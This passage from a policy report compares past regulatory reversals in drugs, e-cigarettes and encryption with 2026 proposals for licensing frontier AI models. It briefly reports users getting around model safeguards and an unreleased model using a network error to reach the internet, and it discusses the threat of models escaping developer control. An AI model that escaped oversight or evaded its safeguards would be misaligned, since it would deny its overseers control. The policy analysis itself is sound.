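Peltzman also found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out bad drugs. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, a difference he thought too small to matter much. The FDA, by contrast, found that a third of older drugs did not work, but it also reviewed combinations of existing drugs, which the association's experts particularly disliked, while Peltzman looked only at new ingredients. His figures therefore probably understate what the law achieved.

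The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that other lists of important drugs did show a fall. They raise a more serious objection, that Peltzman's model included nothing about the supply of new drugs, so its estimate of the law's effect included every change in supply after 1962. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious even without a new law.

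To separate these effects, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not tighten its rules as much until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar, which explains only part of the decline. The law's effect may have been larger, because British companies also developed drugs with the American market in mind.

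Some of the harm also came from how the FDA applied the law. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, when one skeptical official had the power to block them. The agency began to fix this in 1970, without a change in the law.

### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes went on sale in the United States around 2007. The FDA tried to stop imports by calling them unapproved drug products, but in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could regulate them only as tobacco products unless the seller claimed they had a medical benefit. A 2009 law had given the FDA power over tobacco, but the agency had to issue a rule before it could use that power on e-cigarettes, which it did in May 2016. By then about three million American middle and high school students were using them.

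The 2009 law exempted tobacco products that were on sale on February 15, 2007, which included most ordinary cigarettes but almost no e-cigarettes. Companies could keep selling cigarettes that had killed people for decades, but a company with a new and probably less harmful product had to prove that selling it was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This meant showing that the benefit to smokers who would switch outweighed the harm to young people who would start.

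The FDA let e-cigarettes already on the market stay on sale while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the deadline to 2022. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and a judge ordered an earlier deadline, which was then delayed by the pandemic to September 9, 2020. Companies applied for more than 6.5 million products, because every combination of flavor, size and nicotine strength counted separately. One company applied for about 4.5 million of them.

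Within a year the FDA had refused more than 946,000 flavored products for lack of evidence. In all, it has rejected more than 26 million applications, many because they were incomplete. By July 2025 it had authorized 39 products, all tobacco or menthol flavored. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the FDA had unfairly changed its evidence requirements.

Many sellers ignored the result. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the number of different e-cigarette devices on sale had nearly tripled since 2020 to more than 9,000, mostly because of unauthorized disposable ones from China. The manufacturers were beyond the FDA's reach, importers could change a brand name quickly, and thousands of small shops sold the products. The FDA sent warning letters and fined some shops, and officials seized shipments, but the products stayed on sale. The rule worked best on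 large companies with American assets. Juul, once the market leader, stopped selling its fruit flavors before the deadline, and buyers who wanted them could get them from companies that broke the law.

The reversal may still have helped. The share of high school students who used e-cigarettes fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2024. But Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the pandemic kept teenagers at home, so nobody can say how much of the fall the FDA's refusals caused.

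### Encryption

Americans could use or sell any encryption they liked at home, but exporting it required a license, as exporting weapons did. The strength of encryption depends largely on key length, because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but it needs more than two years to test all the 56-bit keys. For most of the 1990s, companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

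The export rules had some support from researchers at first. Vermeer writes that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the organizers of a scientific meeting in the 1970s that talks on cryptography could break the arms rules, which led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA began discussions with universities, and they agreed on limited security reviews. This agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption and felt excluded from decisions about it.

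The rules also produced absurd results. The government let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge refused to overturn that decision. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favor, holding that the license requirement unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court set that ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court could decide.

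So the courts put pressure on the government without forcing it to act. Congress also applied pressure, and by 1999 most members of the House had signed on to a bill to end the controls. President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys, but most customers did not want such products. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped that approach and let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

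This reversal happened without a disaster. The cost of the old rule had grown with online business, and a 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made outside the United States. The companies that wanted change were rich and well organized, while the people it might harm, such as victims of crimes the police could no longer investigate, were not yet identifiable.

### What the reversals had in common

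| Reversal | What brought it on | Who made the change | Products already on sale | Who gained commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838–71 | Explosions and fires | Congress | Covered from the start | Owners, after 1852 |
| Medicines, 1938 | Sulfanilamide deaths | Congress | Mostly exempt | Makers of older drugs |
| Medicines, 1962 | Thalidomide | Congress | FDA reviewed them over two decades | Large drug companies |
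| E-cigarettes, 2016–20 | Rising use by teenagers | FDA, under a 2009 law | Could stay until the deadline, then needed approval | Makers of older cigarettes; a few large e-cigarette companies |
| Encryption, 1996–2000 | Online business, lawsuits | President and Commerce Department | No comparable issue | Software companies |

In 1838, 1938 and 1962, Congress already had a bill when the disaster happened. Lawmakers could therefore respond quickly, but they passed whatever had been prepared. The 1838 bill was weak, so the law was weak despite ten weeks of public anger. The 1962 bill was largely about whether drugs worked, so Congress responded to a safety disaster with a test of effectiveness.

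Reversing a default took enforcement as well as a law. When the steamboat law passed in 1838, there was no agency to run the inspections. Steamboats were already becoming safer without effective regulation, and inspection added measurably to that trend only after 1852, when inspectors had a definite test and the government paid them. The FDA had good lawyers and scientists when it took on e-cigarettes, but it had too little power over thousands of shops and foreign factories.

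Exempting existing products makes a law easier to pass because their makers have less reason to fight it, but it also leaves the old risks in place. In 1962 Congress chose instead to have old drugs reviewed, which removed many useless ones, but slowly. The FDA had little choice but to review e-cigarettes, because nearly all of them had arrived after the law's cutoff date for exemption.

Industry usually got something in return. The 1852 steamboat law made the government pay for inspections, as western owners wanted, and at their request dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after 1962. Benefits like these probably softened industry's opposition, though they don't prove that it wanted the laws.

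The encryption case somewhat supports the idea that permissive rules are harder to tighten than strict ones are to loosen. The government gave up its main encryption controls less than four years after the National Academies criticized them, without a disaster or a new statute. Steamboat regulation took 28 years to get from the first failed bill in 1824 to a law that worked. But strict rules can also last, as when Congress kept its controls on airline fares for four decades.

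When the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the other conditions were missing, and no safety law followed for eight years. The House ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. A bill to require federally funded inspections failed in 1832, while the experiments were under way. Congress had no agreed explanation for the explosions, and many members believed that the Constitution protected owners from such interference. By the time the *Moselle* exploded, the researchers had reported, the president supported a law, and the Senate had passed a bill.

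The diet drug dinitrophenol fits this pattern less well. It killed and blinded people in the 1930s while a bill for a stronger drug law was before Congress, but Congress did not pass it then. The victims were scattered over several years, so there was no single event like the sulfanilamide deaths. Industry was also still insisting that the Federal Trade Commission, not the FDA, should control drug advertising. Congress settled that dispute in the commission's favor in early 1938, a few months before it passed the drug law. The sulfanilamide deaths may therefore get more credit for the law than they deserve.

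## Which precedents fit artificial intelligence?

Congress again has bills ready before a disaster, this time on artificial intelligence. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to train. An American company still does not need a federal license to train or release one.

### What companies must do in late 2026

Lawmakers usually identify a frontier model by how much computation was used to train it. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses serious risks at 10²⁵.

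| Place | Before training | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing | Nothing; companies may choose to give the government early access | No general power, though export controls can cut off foreign users |
| California, New York, Illinois | Nothing specific to training | Publish a safety framework and information about the model | None; the states rely mainly on fines |
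| European Union | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold | Document and test the model, and reduce serious risks | The Commission can restrict or recall it |
| China | No approval, but rules on training data | Security assessment and registration of services for the public | Regulators can withhold registration |

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law (IAPP, *The New Frontier*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that also makes companies hire an independent auditor. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same main elements in all three laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident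 reporting.

In California the company writes the framework and decides how much risk is too much. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but can't reject the framework as too weak.

The EU's rules require companies to notify the Commission but not to get its approval for a model. China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. They look mainly for forbidden content. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to register.

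### A voluntary system with some force behind it

President Trump set the federal policy in an executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

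About ten days later, officials showed how much they could do without a licensing requirement. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got around their safeguards. The company had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report also quotes an analyst who says a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

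The government used a similar mix of requests and dependence to withhold satellite images of the Iran war. Outsiders can't even check the rules for AI. The administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### SB 1047, the law California almost had

California came close to a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond testing, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

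The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models.

Newsom then asked researchers for another approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended the principle "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying, giving up safety and liability provisions. New York's governor also weakened a bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor's amendments removed that ban.

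SB 1047 contained no license, so the veto did not reject licensing. Under the bill, the state would have had to go to court and show that a company had taken an unreasonable risk. The veto left California without a legal duty independent of a company's own promises, and the weaker approach then spread to two other states. So the veto probably did more to set the terms of liability than to establish permission by default, which was already in place when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

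In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the federal government when they were training the largest models and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so Congress never voted on the requirement or on ending it.

### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must prove what | Time limits | Coverage |
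|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Most advanced capabilities | Government judges a model unsafe; the company can challenge this in court | None announced | Likely Google, Anthropic and OpenAI; overrides state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July | More than 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department must justify an emergency order | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable on a new finding | Training, release and internal use |
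| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Matching or exceeding people across many tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | Developers would face reviews under rules still to be written | Pause lasts until a new regulator is ready | All advanced AI development |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Frontier models |
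| OpenAI's proposal, November | Ability beyond set limits | Companies show that their safeguards are adequate | Limits change over time | Companies that agree |

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block a release. In September the senators were still arguing over who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

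The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the developer's size. The largest companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge their safety measures. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to report it, and the secretary of commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

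The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill (2026), would also require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before developing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, but the government could not refuse the statement on safety grounds, because it mostly records who owns the company and how to reach it.

The bill requires safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, and a very useful medical model might save more than that. But if the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. No one has a record of such attacks from which to tell 1 percent from 10, so the decision would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment.

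The trigger also has a weakness, because officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today will have an equally capable successor that takes 10²⁶ in two years, and the law will not cover that successor. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that an overly broad threshold burdens fairly harmless models.

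*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, avoids that problem by basing its ban on what a system can do. It would forbid any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal body had rules and a process for reviewing models. Today's models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how broad the range must be.

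Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained, is closer to the FRONTIER Act. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report it, and a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to stop the release. No other agency could suspend the model.

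In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Within days, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Of the five proposals, this one puts the burden on companies most directly, but it has no legal force.

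### Can promises bind rivals?

The biologists' pause of 1974 held in a small field with cooperative funders. Frontier AI is also a small field, but the few companies in it fund their own work and compete for customers. A company that holds back can't make the others do the same. Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos because the model could find security flaws in the computers of banks and hospitals. That protected people from Mythos for a while, but it didn't oblige anyone else to show the same restraint.

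On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page commitment at the White House to use internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding." The document gives no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). No Chinese company signed it.

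The state laws make a company follow its published framework, much as NIH made its grantees follow the guidelines. But NIH wrote one set of rules for everyone it funded, while each AI company writes its own.

A better match is the argument over local rules, which helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills in 1978. Congress is having the same argument now about AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is equally strong, according to 高. Trump has tried to discourage state laws by threatening to withhold federal money. Dunne credits the threat with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

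The industry's position differs from 1977, when the companies that licensing would have covered hardly existed. In 2026, AI companies are writing draft rules, and at least one accepts that the government should be able to block a release.

### Open weights and foreign models

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run the model without the company that made it. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of capable models, so a user who can't get an American model can often download a slightly weaker one. That looks like the foreign availability that weakened the case for satellite licensing.

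The White House has partly accepted the comparison. Its advisers told companies in August that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now, according to 高. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that such models increase competition and help defenders find security flaws. But if open-weight models are dangerous, the tests would omit dangerous models that nobody can withdraw after release.

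How well the comparison works depends on the harm. If the worry is that a terrorist will ask a model for help, an American restriction fails when an equally capable foreign model is available. If the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control, restricting a model removes one chance of an accident whatever happens abroad, just as a country would want its own reactors to be safe even if its neighbors' were not.

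Even where the concern is misuse, American companies are usually some months ahead. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders could gain time, as the temporary restrictions on the most advanced satellites were meant to do. The bill is stricter than satellite law in one respect. A company may defend itself by showing that a model's information is available elsewhere, but apparently not if the source is another AI model.

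### Has use already spread too far?

More than a billion people use AI. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that AI applications are already "out of the bottle" and that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as regulating the companies that build it. Nepal's attempt to block unregistered social networks shows what can happen when a government takes away something people depend on.

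But developers replace their models every few months, so a government could review new models and leave existing ones alone. It could not do the same with endless scrolling, which is part of a service people already use. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June also shows that customers can lose a product for two weeks without a political crisis, at least while other companies sell similar ones.

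The market for frontier models also meets some of the conditions that make approval workable. It has few producers, and they would come back to the regulator often. Training requires large data centers that inspectors can find. But no test reliably predicts harm, and people don't agree on which harms matter most.

The spread of AI has still made some rules harder to impose. Companies that build products on a model and investors who have paid for the data centers will resist anything that delays the next model. That resistance will probably be greater in 2028 than it is now.

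### Are agencies drifting?

No federal agency has claimed the power to license AI models, in the way the FDA claimed power over genetic tests, so there is no unused authority to lose. Trump's order disclaims any power to license AI models.

The resemblance is that the government tends to act without a public rule. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June, it used an export power meant for a different purpose. In August, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and objected that the rules kept changing. The administration had put no single official in charge. Trump has since planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

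Companies may come to treat this arrangement as settled, and Congress could then write it into law. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from surprises like the one in June, but it would also leave officials with no alternative if 90-day orders proved too weak.

The AI laws give regulators more evidence than the FDA had about laboratories' tests. SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would add a national register of large developers.

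### Three differences from the earlier cases

A drug does no harm to the public until someone takes it, but an AI company can use a model internally months before release to write code and help build the next model. A rule that begins at release would not have covered an incident in September 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model used a network error to gain limited access to the internet and the company paused some training (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

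Recombinant DNA is a partial precedent. Its danger also began in the laboratory, but the microbes did not help scientists design new ones, as AI models can. To address this, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Some people want companies to evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor, and others want three to nine months of public use first. Lorica doubts the value of waiting for public use, because it may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

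The weights, like encryption software, can also be copied. An inspector can seize a shipment of medicine, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Unlike encryption software, frontier models are expensive to train, so control is relatively easy before the weights leave the company and nearly impossible afterwards. Requiring a license to release a model would not prevent theft, so the company's security matters as much as the regulator's decision.

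Of the ways AI differs from earlier technologies, its pace of improvement would most affect how any rule works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours and reports that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the figure would grow by about a fifth during a 30-day review and about tenfold in a year. It would roughly triple in the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would give officials to write their main rules.

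METR mostly measures ability at software tasks, which is not the same as danger. Still, the period Collingridge described, between knowing enough about a technology to control it and being too late to do so, could be very short. A test that was adequate when officials chose it may be too easy by the time they apply it.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress can regulate a national market in AI models, but the president can't create a licensing system alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Courts would probably require that permission for AI licensing too.

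The harder question is free speech. A court would first have to decide whether releasing a model is speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be speech, but a model's weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read. It is also unsettled whether a model's outputs are protected. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

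If releasing a model does count as speech, the form of the license matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must likewise persuade a judge before it can stop a release. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and prove the case at a later hearing. In 2002 the Court relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on what people say, so a license based on weapons risk or security would have a better chance in court than one based on a model's opinions.

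Laws that only require disclosure can also fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Safety frameworks seem easier to defend because they concern physical dangers.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, an investment firm with large holdings in AI companies, raises a separate objection to state laws. It argues that states may not burden trade far beyond their borders for small local benefits. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. That ruling makes the objection harder to defend in court, unless a state treats outside companies worse than its own.

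### What each view recommends

People who favor permission by default want general law and industry regulators to handle most uses of AI. Their main federal request is for a single statute that overrides state rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating. The R Street Institute lists New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of AI policy. Yet the RAISE Act concerns catastrophes, which Thierer and Wildavsky both treated as exceptions to trial and error. To be consistent, the act's opponents should say what evidence would place a frontier model among those exceptions.

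Those who fear drift want limits before more people and businesses depend on the technology. The Sanders and Casar bill proposes the strongest limits and would also make the United States seek international agreements. But the new regulator would have to write its rules while development stopped at home and perhaps continued abroad, and companies could challenge each definition in court. A more modest approach would require registration and reports on internal use now, so that officials have evidence when they need it.

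People who want the rule to fit the technology would probably choose something like the FRONTIER Act, with a trigger that officials can tighten or loosen. They would regulate ordinary uses through existing agencies and reserve the power to stop a model for catastrophic risks. This depends on evaluators whom companies can't influence. Lorica notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities received top ratings. He prefers Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products for failures using independent standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and hire its verifier, although the Commerce Department could revoke the verifier's license.
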